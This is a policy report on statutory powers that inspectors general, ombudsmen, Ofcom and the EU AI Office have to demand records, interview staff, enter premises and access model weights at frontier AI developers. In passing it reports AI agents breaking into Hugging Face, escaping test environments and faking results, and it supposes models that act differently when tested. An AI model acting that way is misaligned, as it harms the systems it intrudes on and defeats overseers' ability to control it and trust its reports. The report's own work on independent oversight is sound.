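# Statutory document and premises-entry powers for independent inspectors of AI developers

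## What safety records are, and what powers inspectors can hold

Ombudsmen, inspectors general and regulators in many countries can order an organisation to hand over documents and answer questions, and some of them can enter its premises. Legislatures mostly wrote these powers with government departments and established industries in mind. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, still largely choose which outsiders see their evidence on risk. Anyone who wants independent oversight of these companies therefore needs to know what a public inspector could make them show and what they could refuse.

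*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed giving regulators "visibility" into frontier development, and considered a supervisory authority with the power to find and punish breaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers that did open their files typically did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they had considerable say over timing, scope and publication.

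### The records

A developer's safety records are its internal evidence on risk. Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of access that an outside examiner might want, down to casual conversations with employees. The written material among them falls roughly into six classes, each with its usual home in the company's systems:

- Test results and logs, meaning the prompts, scoring rules and transcripts from experiments on what a model can do. An example is the transcript of an AI agent attempting a hacking exercise, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A log system holds it.
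- Training-run records, for instance a ledger that sets the computing power a company declared for a run against the amount its machines logged. The raw figures come from the training cluster, the bank of linked chips that did the work.
- Incident reports, such as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Drafts and final text sit in a document store.
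- Security records, such as the list of people who can open the model files, or an alert that an agent has left its test environment. These live in access-control and monitoring systems.
- Risk decisions: board minutes, release checklists, and formal assessments like Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, one section of which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed from outside. These are also in a document store, though companies often keep board papers apart.
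- The messages around those decisions, in email, ticketing systems and chat. The thread in which an engineer tells a manager that something looks wrong belongs here.

An incident report is the company's own account, and an examiner would check it against the other five classes of records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Outsiders know this because OpenAI included it in its report. If OpenAI had left it out, the evidence would have stayed in alerts and tickets that no outsider could demand. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the same report for containing essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. Any reasoning they wrote down would be in the company's internal messages.

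According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), incident reporting relies largely on public data, so it misses information such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. The paper proposes collecting three things after an incident: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. An inspector drafting a demand could reasonably start from that list.

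### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. The developer saves them as files, including snapshots taken during training, called checkpoints. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and anyone who has one can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's monitoring and remove any safeguards.

Reading records carries a smaller and different risk than copying a model's weights. A leaked log may embarrass the company, help a competitor or, if it comes from a hacking test, show an attacker a working technique, but whoever obtains it does not get the model. An inspector who copies the weights creates a second place from which they can be stolen, and must protect that copy as well as the developer protects its own. Published security levels for AI developers grade how well weights are protected from theft.

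There is decent evidence that an organisation known to examine frontier models will attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key from a web application that one of its researchers was running on a personal cloud machine. The application had a flaw that silently switched off its login check. The key gave access only to METR's account for publicly available models, the researcher had no sensitive access, and METR believes the attackers reached none of its most sensitive data. Attackers later probed its public-facing systems. The damage was slight, so the episode is weak evidence about what a determined thief could do.

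Most of what inspectors might want is not in the model weights. Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of access, only one of which is to the weights, and for that one they have in mind "privacy-preserving" access rather than a copy.

### The powers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives nearly all the relevant powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator, for use on online services such as social media platforms. Ofcom can use them on a company because it runs a service that the Act regulates, not because it trains AI models. An inspector could therefore hold every power described below and still have no authority over a frontier developer.

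A notice to produce, which some systems call a subpoena or a request for information, is a written legal demand for documents or information. It has the widest reach of these powers. Under Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), an information notice can go to any person who appears to have the information or to be able to generate or obtain it. An inspector with a similar power could therefore write to a developer's cloud provider or outside testers as well as to the developer. The notice must describe what the regulator wants and why, and set a deadline. Its weakness is that the inspector must therefore know roughly what to ask for, and the company conducts the search. Ofcom partly makes up for this by expecting a recipient that lacks the information to explain what searches it made. Ofcom's *Statement* on the guidance records that the regulator also added data preservation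 notices in December 2025, which are relevant to safety records because companies delete logs.

Compelled interviews can provide information that nobody wrote down. Ofcom expects to use interviews when it needs the root cause of a failure or first-hand accounts, or when few records exist. Only once it has opened an investigation may it summon officers and employees, and people who held those posts at the relevant time, even if they are outside the United Kingdom. Ofcom can also order an audit under Schedule 12 to the Act, *OFCOM’s powers of entry, inspection and audit*. An audit notice can require the company to make staff available for interview, but no more than the number who are willing.

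Entry power is authority to go onto premises and examine what is there. It lets an inspector find documents that a company left off its list, watch how staff actually work, and ask them what a file means or where the rest of it is. Under *OFCOM’s powers of entry, inspection and audit*, Ofcom may enter business premises without a warrant at a reasonable hour after giving seven days' notice. Because notice gives a company time to remove or alter evidence, Ofcom can also seek a warrant. A justice of the peace may grant one on sworn evidence of a suspected breach and of relevant material on the premises, if at least one of six further conditions is met. One of these is that giving notice would defeat the object of entry. Ofcom describes the threshold for using these powers as high and does not expect to enter premises often.

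A law can let inspectors enter premises without letting them copy or seize anything. A copy preserves a document as it stood that day, so specialists can study it elsewhere and compare it with later versions. Seizure takes the original, which stops anyone from changing it further. A seized computer may also contain deleted files and traces of when somebody changed them. Ofcom's officers may copy documents on an ordinary visit but need a warrant to seize anything.

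Two provisions are alarming for a company that holds model weights. An officer with a warrant may seize "any equipment found on the premises", and may also require electronic information accessible from the premises to be produced in a form the officer can take away. The second provision seems to cover data on servers abroad that staff can open from a British office. *OFCOM’s powers of entry, inspection and audit* exempts homes and legally privileged material from these powers, but not model weights or trade secrets generally. Ofcom must act proportionately and would search only to investigate a breach of online safety duties, so it seems unlikely to seize weights. But the text does not rule this out, and an AI inspection law copied from such a schedule would also leave it possible.

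Remote access suits a company with no local premises. Ofcom can require a provider to let it watch, in real time, how a system operates or performs in a test, and it expects to use an ordinary screen-sharing call in most cases. Inspectors see the live system rather than a description of it, and no files need to leave the company. But they see only what employees bring up on the screen, because Ofcom may not control the service itself.

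Testing a model can answer questions that no one at the company ever asked and that its records therefore don't cover. Ofcom can order a company to run a test. The regulator sets the parameters and may supply the data, while employees perform the test, usually in a separate test environment, and normally report aggregate results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal that goes further for serious AI incidents, allowing outside experts to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. A transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion, but not what it would do under different conditions.

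How much a test reveals depends on the examiner's access to the model. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the chain of thought or samples of internal logs, and white-box access adds the model's internal workings, including its weights. Brundage and colleagues also want examiners to test versions with few safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. They say that an examiner with a few weeks of black-box access and few documents could find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but could not detect concealment or a gap between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do. Finding that gap takes months of work with logs, decision records and interviews, along with re-running a sample of the company's own tests to check whether it conducted them as described.

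### Four questions for any inspection law

Inspection laws vary so much in form that it helps to compare them on the same four points: whom they cover, what they compel, what excuses they allow, and what happens if someone refuses.

Who is covered by the Online Safety Act's inspection powers depends on the power. Information notices can go to almost anyone who holds relevant material. Remote viewing applies to providers of regulated services and certain businesses connected to them. Entry applies only to premises in the United Kingdom that a provider uses for its service.

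The grounds for refusal are narrow. A company may withhold material under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, and a person may plead a reasonable excuse for not complying with an inspector on the premises. Commercial sensitivity is not listed as a ground for refusal. Ofcom treats it as a reason to issue a formal notice, sometimes at the company's own request, presumably because the company can then tell business partners who complain that the law required the disclosure.

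*OFCOM's powers of entry, inspection and audit* makes it an offence to intentionally obstruct an inspection, or to knowingly or recklessly give materially false information. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. Officers with a warrant may use reasonable force.

A law can give an inspector strong powers to obtain evidence but limit whom the inspector may investigate. *Part 2 Investigation of complaints relating to listed authorities* (2005) lets the ombudsman for Wales require information from any person he thinks able to supply it, and gives him the High Court's powers over witnesses and documents. However, the investigation has to concern a listed authority. On that wording, a frontier developer might have to give evidence about a Welsh public body that used its model, but the ombudsman could not investigate the developer's own safety decisions.

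### Who does the examining

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints, usually about public bodies, and whose reports are not binding. Ombudsmen can still have considerable powers to gather evidence. Australia's Ombudsman Act 1976, as published on the government's legislation site ComLaw, has separate sections on obtaining documents, examining witnesses and entering premises. If an agency fails to act on a report, the Act provides for further reports, including to Parliament. The Law Reform Commission's *Ombudsman Act 1980* (1980) lets Irish officers enter and search premises in certain disability cases.

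An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency or its programmes, often from inside the agency. The inspector general normally examines a private company only because of the company's dealings with that agency.

A regulator oversees an industry and can usually penalise the firms in it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* is about the form of regulation in which staff have powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use them. The article acknowledges that this gives officials real power, sometimes with little accountability. It argues that this form of regulation should be allowed only where no other approach can work, and that frontier AI is such a case.

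A private auditor has no legal power of its own and works under a contract. In August 2026, for example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on six days at OpenAI's premises, with over a thousand transcripts to read. Their agreement let OpenAI redact non-public information from their account. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to direct government audits because private auditors can pay more, expand faster and bring specialist skills, and because spreading authority among them makes politically motivated investigations less likely. But they think government involvement is probably necessary at the highest of their four levels of assurance, which includes unannounced inspections and is meant to withstand a company that is actively trying to deceive its examiners.

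## What inspector-general statutes allow

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 to fix a conflict of interest. The Senate committee behind the bill objected to auditors and investigators working under the person whose programmes they examined. Safety staff at a frontier developer are in much the same position, because they answer to the executives whose models they assess. But Congress wrote its remedy for government agencies, which causes most of the difficulty in applying it to AI companies.

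The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general created by statute, 63 of them under the 1978 Act. Most cover a single agency, though their investigations can extend to its contractors and grant recipients. They report to the agency head and to Congress, and their audits produce recommendations rather than orders.

### Records, subpoenas and searches

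The Act's section on powers, now in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, gives an inspector general timely access to all records "available to" the agency that relate to its programmes. Another law can restrict this access only if it expressly mentions the inspector general and limits the access. Requests for grand jury material follow a separate procedure, and the Attorney General may refuse them, for example because of a serious threat to national security. Inspectors general also choose their own staff and can pay private specialists for studies and analysis, so an office that cannot interpret an AI agent's logs could hire someone who can.

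An inspector general can read records that are "available to" the department. If an AI developer gives the department test results for a model it is buying, the inspector general can read them without asking the company, but this route provides only what the developer chose to hand over.

An inspector general can subpoena documents and data in any medium, "as well as any tangible thing", including from private companies. If a company refuses, the inspector general has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. In a study, the U.S. Department of Justice identified about 335 administrative subpoena powers across the executive branch and called the Inspector General Act of 1978 the most significant single source of them.

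The literal meaning of "data in any medium" includes model weights. The section on powers does not exempt weights or trade secrets. It requires only that the material be necessary for the inspector general's work. That would be hard to show for weights in most audits and much easier for test logs. Courts have also enforced these subpoenas despite commercial confidentiality. In *United States v. Chevron U.S.A.* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit enforced one for confidential and proprietary information, and considered a protective order sufficient because the inspector general had agreed not to disclose competitive material.

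A company has a better chance if it argues that the inspector general is doing someone else's job. The inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which runs pensions for railway workers, subpoenaed records from Burlington Northern Railroad. Judge King (1993), writing for the Fifth Circuit, upheld a refusal to enforce the subpoena because it served a regularly scheduled tax compliance audit, which the inspector general had no statutory authority to conduct. But ten years later another appeals court, the Third Circuit, enforced a subpoena against the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey, holding that an inspector general could audit health-care providers to prevent fraud in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme.

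The two rulings come from different courts, so they don't set a firm rule. Still, they suggest that an inspector general may examine how a private organisation handles public money but may not take over routine enforcement of rules against private firms. Regular checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments look more like the railway audit than the Medicare one, so an inspector general would probably need a new statute to carry them out.

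Far fewer inspectors general can compel testimony than can compel documents. They can take statements under oath, but their general subpoena power does not let them force someone to attend an interview. A few offices have separate authority to do that. The Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* describes the authority of the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general as the most restricted. That office had to notify the Attorney General ten days in advance, and the Attorney General could block a subpoena that would interfere with an ongoing investigation. The office issued two testimony subpoenas from June to September 2022, and its authority was due to expire on May 31, 2025.

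A U.S. bill described in *House Report 115-799* would have let inspectors general subpoena testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees, after review by a panel. It would not have covered a developer that had no federal contract or grant. Without the power to subpoena testimony, an inspector general with jurisdiction over an AI incident could demand engineers' messages about it but could not make the engineers explain them.

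The 1978 Act gives no general right to enter private premises. The Attorney General can authorise inspectors general and their agents to seek and execute search warrants. The statute lists 25 offices, including those at the Departments of Commerce and Energy, that can receive this authority without showing a need for it. But a warrant requires probable cause to believe someone has committed a violation, so an inspector general cannot visit a company simply to see how it keeps its records. Ofcom can do this with the online services it regulates. The Attorney General can also suspend an office's search powers, and no court may review that decision.

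The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter bars the head of an agency and the next in rank from preventing an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena, but the Congressional Research Service notes that in some cases an agency head can do so for national security reasons. This exception could matter a good deal for frontier AI, because a department that uses a model for military planning or cyber operations might hold some of the most informative records about it and would also have the best grounds for halting the inquiry.

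### Following public money into private firms

An inspector general who covers one agency sees only part of a programme that several agencies run. Congress has sometimes dealt with this by creating a special inspector general, a temporary office that oversees a programme or a sum of money across agencies. The one for Afghanistan reconstruction, for instance, covered all federal funding for that purpose, whereas the Defense Department's own inspector general could examine only that department's share of the work.

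The special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP) is a closer precedent for AI. Through that programme, the 2008 bank rescue, the Treasury put public money into private financial firms. SIGTARP's statute borrowed parts of the 1978 Act's section on powers and required quarterly reports with a detailed statement of spending and revenue. The office's reason to examine a bank was that the bank had taken part in the rescue. It was not a banking supervisor, and it had no such reason to examine a bank that had stayed out. Congress used the same model for pandemic relief, with a special inspector general for certain Treasury programmes.

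All of these offices have closed, and the Congressional Research Service reports that no special inspector general is operating now. A temporary office makes sense for a rescue that ends, but less sense for AI development, which has no obvious end date. Congress can extend such bodies, however. In 2025 it extended the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general who oversee pandemic spending, until 2034.

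Congress has also placed inspectors general over organisations that are not ordinary government agencies, such as the passenger railway company Amtrak. In 2014 it authorised the Transportation Department's inspector general to oversee the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority, a nonfederal body. These precedents are useful but weak for AI, because both organisations provide public transport with heavy government involvement, and neither is much like a company owned by private investors with several competitors.

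A government contract is the nearest equivalent in AI to the bank rescue money. An inspector general auditing a department's purchase of a model could reasonably ask whether the company delivered the version it had tested, whether it disclosed failures it knew about, and which of its employees could see government data. To answer those questions, the inspector general would need test results, incident reports and access lists, which are a large part of a developer's safety records. The audit would not obviously require records about a different model that the company was still training. Grants give inspectors general less access, since frontier developers raise most of their money from private investors.

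An agreement to test a developer's models can also give an inspector general access to some of the developer's documents. If the Commerce Department tested a model before release, its inspector general could read everything the developer had supplied, along with the department's own results and correspondence. But the audit would examine the department's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised or softened a finding after the company complained. A subpoena for the company's internal messages would be harder to defend. If the government paid nothing under the agreement, the inspector general could not rely on the fraud argument that succeeded in the Medicare case.

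In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, no inspector general would have had a clear reason to investigate the company, however serious the break-in, unless a federal agency had bought or tested the model behind the agents. If a department had been using the model, its inspector general could have asked whether OpenAI warned the department about the signs it had missed, and subpoenaed the alerts.

Since a developer can usually decline a contract or a testing agreement, this kind of oversight is partly voluntary. But the government can set terms for companies that want its business. A contract could require a developer to let inspectors visit its offices and to make its staff available for interview, which would make up for two of the main gaps in the 1978 Act. Covering every frontier developer, including those that take no public money, would require a statute that names the companies themselves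 as the bodies to be inspected. Such a statute would be closer to the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues considered than to the 1978 Act.

The Congressional Research Service reports a long-standing criticism that inspectors general concentrate on compliance and outputs and neglect outcomes. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit organisation, gives the example of a job training scheme, where an auditor can count the people who attend (an output) or find out how many of them get and keep a job (an outcome). An AI audit focused on compliance and outputs could establish that a developer had completed every test on its checklist without examining whether those tests could have detected a dangerous model.

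### Inspectors inside secret agencies

In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency each have an inspector general, even though both agencies could object, as AI developers may, that no outsider can examine their most sensitive work without putting it at risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must choose the CIA's inspector general partly on the basis of compliance with the agency's security standards and experience in foreign intelligence.

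A separate inspector general covers the intelligence agencies as a group and must certify in each semiannual report whether the office had "full and direct access to all information" relevant to its work. An AI inspectorate could easily copy this requirement. If the inspector could not certify full access, legislators would know that someone was withholding material, without having to learn what it was.

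Australia has one inspector for several intelligence agencies. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act 1986 allows this official to enter the agencies' premises and examine secret records. The office's staff hold security clearances, a safeguard that could also apply to people who work near model weights. The office can write a classified report for readers entitled to the details and a public version for everyone else.

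These offices are good evidence that an institution can be designed to combine independent inspection with strict secrecy. Staff can read the records where the agency keeps them, and the public can learn the conclusion without seeing the evidence. We cannot infer from the design alone how often the inspectors uncover wrongdoing or how often secrets leak through them.

The arrangement also depends on the inspected body being part of the state. An intelligence agency's records belong to the government. Its officers are public employees whom a minister can order to cooperate, and the legislature that created the inspector also funds the agency. The agency has no shareholders to protect and no competitor who would profit from its files.

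Unlike a government agency, a developer owns its records, can challenge a demand in court, including on constitutional grounds, and may be able to move some of its work to another country. A power to enter an agency's premises also does not extend to the agency's suppliers. If an Australian intelligence agency used a frontier model, the inspector could read the agency's file on the model but could not use the right of entry to enter the developer's offices. A legislature setting up an AI inspectorate could copy the use of security-cleared staff and two versions of each report, but it would have to create the authority over a private company separately.

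### Who can dismiss an inspector

Strong powers to gather evidence have limited use if a president can dismiss the inspector over an unwelcome finding. The president appoints half of the 70 inspectors general, with Senate confirmation, and the heads of their agencies appoint the other half. Nearly all serve indefinitely. The president may remove the presidential appointees for any reason, but for most of them must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive rationale. Congress strengthened this requirement in 2022.

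On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed inspectors general, 18 by the Congressional Research Service's count, without that notice. CBS News reported that the dismissal email cited "changing priorities" and that the dismissals took effect immediately. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*, the agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. The inspectors could no longer see the files for any investigations they had under way.

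Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but she did not reinstate them because he could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. She wrote that the missing notice was "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025), and so did not justify an injunction. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing, with a docket last updated in July 2026. For now, the notice rule remains law, but a president who ignores it risks little.

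The Supreme Court ruled in the other case on June 29, 2026. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held by six votes to three that Congress may not limit the president to removing the commissioners "for cause", meaning for reasons such as neglect of duty. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. This description fits an AI inspectorate rather well, since it would exist to make private companies open their files. The courts would therefore probably strike down a law protecting the head of such a body from dismissal without cause. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, but because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition",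 which a new AI body would lack.

The position of inspectors general is less certain. The Court left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", whose superiors report to the president. Some inspectors general may fall into this category, because the 1978 Act places them under the general supervision of an agency head. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that Judge Jesse Furman found the dismissal of a federal prosecutor unlawful and accused the administration of trying to "upend" settled law on such officers. The ruling gives some support to protecting inspectors who rank below an agency head, but it is one trial court's decision about a prosecutor, and higher courts may disagree.

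A president can also weaken inspectors without dismissing them. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld money that Congress had appropriated for the council that supports inspectors general, and the council shut down for over a month. According to the Congressional Research Service, the shutdown took offline the shared website for inspectors' reports, several offices' own sites, and some of the portals through which people report wrongdoing. An AI inspectorate that relied on tips from developers' employees would be highly vulnerable to a similar shutdown. The agency also cites an early analysis finding that some offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, and press reports that political appointees have taken management posts inside inspectors' offices.

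Congress can still make an inspectorate harder to control by requiring the Senate to approve appointments. If it puts a board in charge, it can also set a quorum or require more than a bare majority, so that the president's party cannot act alone. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might leave a body slow to act or unable to act. An AI inspectorate could lose evidence as a result, because a developer may delete its logs while the board is trying to assemble a majority.

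## AI laws in Europe, Britain and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act applies directly to developers that offer AI in the EU, whereas an American inspector general has power over a private company only through its dealings with the government. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the parts that matter most to frontier developers. The decision to investigate a company therefore ultimately rests with a body that must also consider trade and industrial policy.

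The Act has one set of rules for models and another for systems. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, while a system is the product people use, such as the chatbot itself. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own model must follow both sets. The duties most relevant to frontier safety are in the model rules, but the right to enter premises is in the system rules. Article 55, one of the model rules, requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

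### Demanding documents from a model developer

The Commission's basic tool is *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), reproduced on the legal site Springlex. The Commission may request the documentation the Act requires a developer to draw up, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies. This documentation includes evaluation results and the computing power used in training. The additional information could include incident reports, lists of people with access to the weights, and messages in which staff argued about a test result, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information.

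The power is still narrower than Ofcom's, because Article 91 lets the Commission request material only from the developer, not from others who may hold it. The rules for AI models also do not let the Commission summon employees.

A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Most companies would rather answer than risk the fine, but one whose files contain seriously damaging information might prefer to be fined.

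The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests under them on August 29, according to a law-firm article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. One set concerned safety and security, including evaluations by independent outsiders and how companies monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology and security, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

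The question about outside evaluations seems well chosen, because the answers could show the Commission which models no outsider has properly tested. The public may learn little about the answers, because Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect business secrets and these requests come before any formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

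### Access to the model itself

*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, and the article does not require it to request documents first in that case. The office must consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may also talk to the developer about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.

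The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, lists model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things the Commission may ask for. This leaves little room for a developer to argue that its weights are off limits. A developer could have argued that from the wording of Article 92 alone, which mentions access through software interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the regulation, evaluators may also inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with it, and their access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

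None of the laws in the earlier sections names model weights as something officials may demand. The Commission must specify the components it wants, and the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. A demand for the weights would be hard to justify if the only question were whether a chatbot refuses certain requests. It would be much easier to justify if the Commission suspected that a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, since examiners may need to look inside the model to find out. The regulation does not settle whether evaluators would receive a copy of the weights or work with them on the developer's machines.

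The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that can read the evaluators' prompts could adjust the model to them or work out what the Commission suspects. But access logs also help a company notice when someone is copying its weights. An order that combined access to weights with a ban on logging would weaken that protection while in force, and the regulation does not explain how to reconcile the needs of the evaluation with the security of the weights.

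The Commission may appoint outside experts to conduct an evaluation. Before doing so, it must check their security arrangements, though the regulation sets no standard for these. It must also consider any contract they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many of the people who know how to examine frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. Developers may object to an appointment if they believe the expert lacks the required independence or expertise.

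Besides fines, the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market while it investigates, if the model poses an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission makes an initial finding of a breach. This does not force a company to open its files, but a company about to launch a product would have a strong reason to do so.

More fundamentally, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. The Commission can presumably still ask how a company developed a model it later released, because several duties depend on the answer. Its authority over a model that a company uses only internally is much less certain, even though such a model can cause a serious incident.

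### Entering a developer's offices

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020, a product safety law, to AI systems. The regulation governs market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check toys, machines and other goods on sale in the EU. Its Article 14 requires member states to give these bodies the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections, enter business premises to look for breaches and evidence, and acquire product samples under a cover identity. For AI systems, Article 74 also lets the authorities carry out some of the checks remotely.

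Article 74 also gives the authorities access to the documentation, training data and test data of high-risk systems. These are systems for uses that the Act treats as sensitive, such as recruitment. Authorities may demand source code only if they need it to assess a system and other methods have proved insufficient.

The AI Office supervises most of the products that frontier developers build on their own models. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, the office alone supervises a system if the same company, or another in its group, developed both the system and the model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, the courts, the police and banks. National authorities normally supervise products that separate companies build on frontier models. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the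 office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

The original Act gave the AI Office its powers over a developer's own systems by referring to Regulation 2019/1020. The omnibus set them out in full in a new article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* reproduces. Officials may enter any of a company's business premises in the EU and examine and copy data on any medium. They may also ask staff for explanations, record the answers, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, written while governments were negotiating the text, compared these powers with those for surprise inspections of suspected cartels under competition law.

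Under Article 75a, the AI Office must notify the national authority before an inspection but does not have to warn the company. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, calling on the police where appropriate. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge may check whether the use of force would be arbitrary or excessive but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary. This restriction comes from European court rulings on competition inspections.

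These powers do not extend to models. The omnibus amends Articles 77 and 95 of the AI Act but none of the articles between them, which contain all the Commission's powers over model developers. The implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted twelve days after the omnibus, has no clause on premises either. If a company kept a model on machines that staff could use only from inside its building, the Commission could order the company to provide access and fine it for refusing, but could not send officials in against the company's will.

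The lack of a power to inspect model developers' premises seems deliberate. EU legislators had already written such a power into Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. It expressly lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines, and demand explanations of their algorithms and IT systems. Legislators included no equivalent for model developers in 2024, and the one they added in 2026 covers only AI systems. I don't expect a court to read one into Article 92.

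Some developers, such as Google and Meta, also run platforms that the Digital Services Act covers, so the Commission can already enter their premises to enforce it. But according to the omnibus's preamble, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

An inspection of a chatbot could still reveal a good deal about the model behind it. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans systems that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless they have reasonable safeguards. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, among these safeguards. Inspectors checking compliance would therefore have good reason to read the company's tests of how often the model refuses, but not its tests of whether the model helps with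 biological weapons, because that risk falls under the model rules.

Article 75a allows the Commission to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Since the Act includes the rules on AI models, officials who came across evidence of a breach of Article 55 could probably act on it. But the AI Office must state the subject and purpose of each inspection, and a company could challenge one that looked like a pretext for examining its model.

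For now, inspectors also have few obligations to check. The omnibus postponed most obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Until then, the AI Office can mainly check a developer's systems for banned practices and for transparency, such as whether the company labels AI-generated content.

A company that refuses an inspection faces a fine on the same scale as one that refuses access to a model. The AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the penalty would be about €2.7 million a day and would take roughly seven months to reach the amount of the maximum fine. The office can also order a company to preserve data and documents about its systems. Articles 91 and 92 provide no equivalent power for models, which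 is a serious omission.

### What ombudsmen can see

Article 77 originally let national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including some ombudsmen, request any documentation created under the Act about the high-risk systems listed in one of its annexes (Springlex, *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, 2024). The omnibus removed the reference to that list, so the right now seems to cover other systems too. It also now requires these bodies to apply to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the material from the company if necessary and passes it on. Ombudsmen keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

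In 2024 Ireland designated nine bodies under Article 77, including the Ombudsman, the Ombudsman for Children, the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC). If a family complained that a public body's software had wrongly flagged them for investigation, the Ombudsman could use Article 77 to request the software's technical documentation. If the software was a high-risk system and the documentation did not show whether it had violated anyone's rights, the Ombudsman could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

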